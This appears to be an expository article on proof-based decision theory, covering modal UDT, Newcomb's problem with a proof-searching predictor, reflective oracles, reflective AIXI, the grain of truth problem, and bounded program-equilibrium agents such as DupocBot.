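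If there are finitely many outcomes, an agent can achieve the same effect by looking for the best outcome first, as modal UDT does. The general theorem allows unboundedly many, so there may be no best outcome to start from. The theorem leaves open whether an agent that fails to stop for some possible sets of answers could also be optimal, as long as those answers never come up. It also has little bearing on universes with several agents, because if another agent consults an oracle too, PA may be unable to prove what any action leads to.

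### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

Mihaly Barasz and Herreshoff had already written a program that works out what two modal agents do against each other. It was fast enough to verify the examples in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), but *A primer on provability logic* left open whether the same techniques would work for UDT. In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares extended the program to modal UDT. The agent's Haskell code is a few lines long and closely follows the verbal description, with one loop over outcomes and another over actions.

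They tried the program on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor puts the million in the box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. The program calculated that modal UDT takes its default action, the one it takes when it finds no proof. Fallenstein and Soares had earlier derived a different result on a whiteboard. They rechecked their proof, found a mistake, and then proved the program's result by hand.

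The case is small enough to work through by hand, using levels. At level 0 we suppose that PA is inconsistent, so every formula □A is true. At level 1 PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. At every level above 0, □A is true if A is true at all the levels below. As the levels increase, the value of any formula without variables eventually stops changing, and that final value is its actual truth value.

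Let p be "the agent takes one box", so the box is full exactly when □p. The agent tries the payoffs 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0 in that order, checking both actions for each payoff. The following table shows what happens, whichever action the agent checks first.

| Level | One-boxing tried first | Two-boxing tried first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxes, full, 1,000,000 | two-boxes, full, 1,001,000 |
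| 1 | two-boxes, full, 1,001,000 | two-boxes, empty, 1,000 |
| 2 | two-boxes, empty, 1,000 | one-boxes, empty, 0 |
| 3 | one-boxes, empty, 0 | one-boxes, empty, 0 |
| 4 and above | default action, empty | one-boxes, empty, 0 |

In the first column, every search succeeds at level 0, so the agent acts on the first sentence it tries, "one-boxing gives 1,001,000". It one-boxes, the box is full, and it gets 1,000,000, which makes the sentence false at level 0 and therefore unprovable at all higher levels. At level 1 the agent tries "two-boxing gives 1,001,000". This sentence is true at level 0 because the agent did not two-box there, so the agent two-boxes. The box is still full, because the agent one-boxed at the only lower level. At level 2 the same sentence holds at both lower levels, so the agent two-boxes again, but the box is empty. The only sentence still provable at level 3 is "one-boxing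 gives 1,000,000", so the agent one-boxes and gets nothing. By level 4 each of the eight possible sentences is false at some lower level, and the agent falls back on its default.

The order in which the agent tries the actions matters. Fallenstein and Soares's result holds when the agent tries one-boxing first. When it tries two-boxing first, "one-boxing gives 0" is true at every level and is the only one of the eight sentences that PA proves, so the agent one-boxes and gets 0, whatever its default. In PA+1, the agent that tries two-boxing first can prove that two-boxing gives 1,000, and it two-boxes. The result for the agent that tries one-boxing first doesn't change.

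An agent that always one-boxes gets the million here, because PA proves that it one-boxes. This does not contradict the optimality theorem, because the problem is not extensional, as its outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent. LaVictoire and Herreshoff showed that no modal decision theory can be optimal on all problems of this kind. They used two universes. The agent succeeds in one if PA proves that it takes a certain action, and in the other if PA proves that it does not. For each universe, some constant agent succeeds. But at level 0 every boxed formula is true, so a fully modalized theory takes the same action in both universes. PA proves only what holds at every level, so the theory fails in at least one of them.

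### Comparing agents and comparing actions

The optimality theorem is about whether a different agent would have done better in the same problem. *Third-person counterfactuals* treats a second question as the one that really matters, namely whether the same agent would have done better by taking a different action. It recalls that Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran chose the first question because it looked easier. The two questions have different answers for evil problems. A constant agent would do better than the theory on the theory's evil problem, but the problem would still have punished the theory if it had acted differently.

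Fallenstein proposed that an action leads to an outcome if PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome occurs" and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. The second condition excludes spurious counterfactuals. The definition sometimes gives no answer, which Fallenstein preferred to a wrong one. For an agent that always takes its third action, it doesn't determine what the first would have led to. It also gives no answer for two actions whose payoffs depend on whether PA is consistent, because PA then can't settle what either leads to. If every action leads to a definite outcome in this sense, modal UDT takes the action with the best outcome.

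The post announced a counterexample, which Fallenstein gave in a follow-up. Suppose a2 always pays 5, while a1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take a1, in which case it pays 0. PA proves only truths, so any agent that takes a1 gets 10. But if modal UDT tries a1 first, its fixed point is a1 ↔ □⊥, which means the agent would take a1 only if PA were inconsistent. In that case PA would also prove that the agent does not take a1, and a1 would pay 0. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes a1, it gets 0", and the agent takes a2 and gets 5.

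Fallenstein's definition classifies the agent as optimal here, because PA does not prove that the agent avoids a1, and so "a1 leads to 0" counts as genuine information. The implicit chicken rule causes this problem. It ensures that PA can't rule out the agent taking a1, but the agent takes a1 only in situations where PA proves that it won't, and these situations are poor guides to what taking a1 would really bring. An agent that uses PA+1 and tries a1 first does get 10, but one can build a similar problem for any stronger system.

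### Predictors and agents with different proof systems

A comment under the post on third-person counterfactuals suggested starting with PA and moving to PA+1, PA+2 and so on when the searches fail. This became "escalating modal UDT", which uses a stronger system for each new search. LaVictoire conjectured, roughly, that a predictor using PA+n could predict such an agent if n exceeded the number of searches, but this turned out to be false. Suppose a2 always yields 5, and a1 yields 10 if PA+n proves that the agent takes a2, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes a2, but PA+n cannot prove it. A correct prediction can also make the outcome worse. If a1 instead yields 0 when PA+n proves that the agent will not take it, and 10 otherwise, the agent takes a2 and gets 5, as predicted, while an agent that always takes a1 gets 10.

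The outcome in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent's proof system can establish that the predictor's is reliable. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works out two cases using PA and ZFC, the standard set theory. ZFC proves that PA is sound. In the first case, the predictor uses PA and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent's calculation is therefore finite, so PA can prove its result by following it step by step. ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. It follows that one-boxing gives 1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes and the box is full.

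The second case swaps the two systems. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The predictor's search is now finite, so PA can prove its result. If the predictor filled the box, PA would prove that two-boxing gives 1,001,000. If the predictor left it empty, PA would prove that two-boxing gives 1,000. The agent would two-box either way. ZFC can prove this, so the predictor leaves the box empty. Because the agent can work out the prediction, it gets 1,000 rather than 1,000,000.

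A commenter noted that PA cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so two-boxing may be the right choice here. They still found it worrying that PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets 0" but not "if the agent takes one box, it gets 1,000,000". An agent that could prove both statements, or neither, would at least not treat one of them as the truth about an action it never takes.

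## Later work: reflective oracles and agents without oracles

A halting oracle can only answer questions about ordinary programs. If it could also predict programs that consult it, someone could write a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 0 or 1 and then outputs the other, so neither answer would be right. The agents in Fallenstein's tutorial avoid this problem because they only check what PA proves. However, PA may prove neither a sentence nor its negation. The evil problems rely on this gap, and the stronger systems PA+n are meant to narrow it.

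Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, changed the oracle instead. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, no pair of choices is stable, because the loser would foresee the result and switch. Halting oracles don't help, since each player would then have to predict a program that uses one.

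Classical game theory solves this by letting players randomize. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. But this theory starts from a list of players and treats them differently from everything else in the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat other agents as ordinary parts of their environment, so they put the randomness in the oracle.

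### What a reflective oracle answers

The machines in this setting can flip coins and call an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number between 0 and 1, and M is a machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1 when run with O. The query asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. O is reflective if it obeys the following rule for every query.

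- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, and may choose at random.

Separate calls to O are independent, even when they repeat the same query. M may call O too, so the rule's restrictions on O's answers depend partly on those answers.

Consider a machine M that queries O on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of O's answer. Let q be the probability that O answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so O would always have to answer 1, making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, O would always have to answer 0, making q equal to 0. The only consistent value is q = 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the only case where the rule allows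 O to answer randomly. With a different threshold p, O answers 1 with probability 1 − p and M outputs 1 with probability p, so there is again no paradox.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof uses a fixed point, although a different kind from those in provability logic. A table can list, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1 and, for every machine, a value meant to be the probability that the machine outputs 1. Most such tables are inconsistent, but any of them can be corrected as follows.

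1. For each query (M, p), compare M's listed value with p. If the value is greater, the new probability of answering 1 is 1. If it is smaller, the new probability is 0. If they are equal, any probability is allowed.
2. For each machine, look one step ahead. If the machine has halted, its new value is its output. If it performs an ordinary step, it takes the listed value of the machine it turns into. If it flips a coin or calls the oracle, its new value is the average of the listed values of the two machines it could turn into, weighted by the probabilities of the two results.

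A table describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own possible corrections. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires the possible corrections of any table to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two corrections is also a correction. The oracle needs to randomize to meet this requirement. The required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as M's value rises past p, so the rule allows every probability in between when the value is exactly p.

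The usual proof that Nash equilibria exist relies on the same kind of theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to turn some finite sets of queries into finite games whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. Each query (M, p) becomes a player who receives p if they choose 0. If they choose 1, they receive, on average, the probability that M outputs 1. Additional players copy these strategies to represent repeated, independent calls to the oracle.

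Reflective oracles and modal UDT developed on the same forum at the same time. Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) presented the idea of reflective oracles in the language of set theory on 15 November, the same day as the primer on provability logic. It names randomized strategies and an earlier principle of Christiano's for probabilistic logic as its main inspirations, and doesn't mention modal agents. In a comment, Christiano described a version using oracle machines, which he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Taylor that April. The two approaches share an author and both address self-reference, but there is no sign that reflective oracles grew out of the modal work.

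### Causal agents and Nash equilibria

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* use causal decision theory, which compares actions by what they cause. To evaluate an action, an agent considers what would happen if its output were replaced with that action. It can't simply simulate the environment, because the environment may contain another agent that is simulating the first.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities V0 and V1 between 0 and 1. We can build a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (V1 − V0 + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent makes the query (E, 1/2) and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 has utility 1 and action 1 has utility 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomize.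 E can safely run an environment containing many such agents, because each makes only one oracle call and then stops.

When several of these agents play a game, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the rule on their queries. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play. Fallenstein acknowledged this when Slepnev asked about bargaining problems.

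Slepnev also asked whether the agents would defect against each other in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein replied that they would, and did not consider this a desirable feature. Each agent compares cooperating and defecting while holding the other's action fixed, so defecting is always better, even against an exact copy. FairBot and Slepnev's 2011 agent, by contrast, cooperate with their own copies.

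### From AIXI to the grain of truth

Reflective oracles were next applied to Solomonoff induction and AIXI, two idealized models of learning. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by considering every program that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. Marcus Hutter's AIXI uses a similar mixture of possible environments to choose actions. Both are uncomputable but consider only computable environments. As MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* points out, AIXI therefore cannot accurately model an opponent that is another AIXI.

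Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, replaced the ordinary programs with machines that use a reflective oracle. Some of these machines never halt, so they used a stronger form of the rule that also covers such machines. To obtain a prediction from a machine M that might loop, they built a machine N that always gives an answer. N flips a coin and queries the oracle about M with threshold 1/2. On heads, N returns the oracle's answer. On tails, N uses the answer to move the threshold to 1/4 or 3/4 and starts again.

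This gives the right probabilities. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise outputs 0, the oracle's answers at successive thresholds are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. N returns the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and the third with probability 1/8. It therefore returns 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3.

The resulting predictor can consider worlds that contain the predictor. Even if the environment always produces the bit that the predictor considers less likely, the predictor learns to assign each bit probability 1/2. Similarly, a reflective AIXI that learns it is facing other reflective AIXIs roughly plays a Nash equilibrium.

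This led to a solution to an older problem in game theory. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability to the strategies the others use. This condition is hard to meet because the best response to a set of possible strategies often lies outside the set. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one set that meets the condition contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed time or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. If we add the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best response is no longer in the set.

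In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used the set of all strategies that a machine with a reflective oracle can carry out. This set contains every computable strategy. It also contains the best responses to beliefs about the set, because a machine can use the oracle to form these beliefs and then to compare actions.

If the players don't know which game they are playing, Bayesian learning can still fail. Leike and colleagues describe two players of Matching Pennies who each expect to get nothing forever if they depart from a certain routine. Neither ever tries anything else, so they never reach an equilibrium. Agents that use Thompson sampling act on a hypothesis drawn at random according to their current beliefs, and they explore enough to converge.

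The same paper shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, although it can never determine how close they are. The program searches for approximate answers to the first k queries, checks them by running the machines for k steps, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end.

It follows that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. If some machine could decide halting with the help of any reflective oracle, then, given a limit-computable one, a machine could calculate the oracle's answer about itself closely enough to do the opposite without any randomness, which would violate the rule. This affects one of several proposals on the forum for combining reflective oracles with UDT. In a comment under agilecaveman's July 2015 post *A closer look at program based UDT*, orthonormal suggested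 using a reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt, including programs that call the same oracle. Taken literally, this can't work for every reflective oracle.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, acknowledge in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one, extend reflective oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs, and construct an agent that holds consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

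*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) centers on agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so an action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The agents choose the action that would be the best news, as evidential decision theory recommends, so they can cooperate with an identical copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This suggests that the defection in the 2015 paper came from causal decision theory and not from the oracle. These agents cooperate for a different reason than FairBot does, since they treat similarity as evidence and don't need to read the other agent's code.

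Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies sequences that are only partly predictable, such as one in which every even bit repeats the bit before it while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Standard Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern. For the reflective version, Kusum constructs a hypothesis that uses the rule for even bits and the predictor's own forecasts for odd bits. Because of the oracle, this hypothesis is already among the predictor's hypotheses, so its advantage over the predictor has a bound that depends on the length of the rule's description. The predictor therefore has to learn the rule.

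### Replacing the oracle with a limit on proof length

According to the slides for the 2015 paper on AIXI, the real world contains no reflective oracles. Agents that search for proofs can do without an oracle more simply, by considering only proofs of at most k symbols. There are finitely many of these, so an ordinary program can check them all, though this would take an impractically long time.

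The study of programs that read each other's code is now called open-source game theory. Each player submits a program, and a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so even a trivial difference in the code makes two such programs defect. FairBot avoids this weakness. Its proof is now a standard example, appearing in *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, and in an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

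The bounded version of FairBot is called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). This may be surprising, because neither copy can cooperate until it has found a proof about the other, and a short proof cannot contain an infinite regress.

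The reason is a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let A(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₖA(k) mean that A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. If the system proves □ₖA(k) → A(k) for all sufficiently large k, then it also proves A(k) for all sufficiently large k.

1. Let A(k) be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". The code gives □ₖA(k) → A(k), because the program cooperates if it finds the proof.
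2. By the bounded theorem, a single proof establishes A(k) for every k above some number.
3. To get a proof for one particular k, we add a few lines that apply the general result to it. Writing down k takes a number of symbols that grows only with the logarithm of k.
4. For large k, the whole proof is therefore shorter than k symbols. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Slepnev objected in 2011 that any limit on proof length is arbitrary. Here, at least, the exact limit doesn't matter once it is large enough.

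Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. They used a proof system that treats the names of the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because the system proves only truths. It therefore defects while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. Language models wrote most of those lines.

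Some match-ups remain unresolved because a program may need to prove that another program's search fails, and such a proof doesn't always fit within that search's length limit. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of something false. So it defects. If a proof of at most k symbols could always establish the result of a failed search, the program would have found that proof and cooperated.

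For unbounded agents, a stronger system solves this problem. The modal agent PrudentBot, for example, uses PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against a program that always defects, because PA alone can't prove that a proof search fails. For agents with bounded searches, a stronger system isn't enough, and the length of the proof matters. The agent's proof system can prove for any particular n that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about n symbols. DupocBot's behaviour against some opponents depends on the answer.

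Duclaux and colleagues therefore calculated their results under both assumptions. They simulated populations of eight different programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation if the short proofs don't exist, and 95.9% did if they do exist. They then gave the programs only partial information about their opponents. Cooperation generally increased with the amount of information, except in a few narrow ranges where the programs had very little of it.
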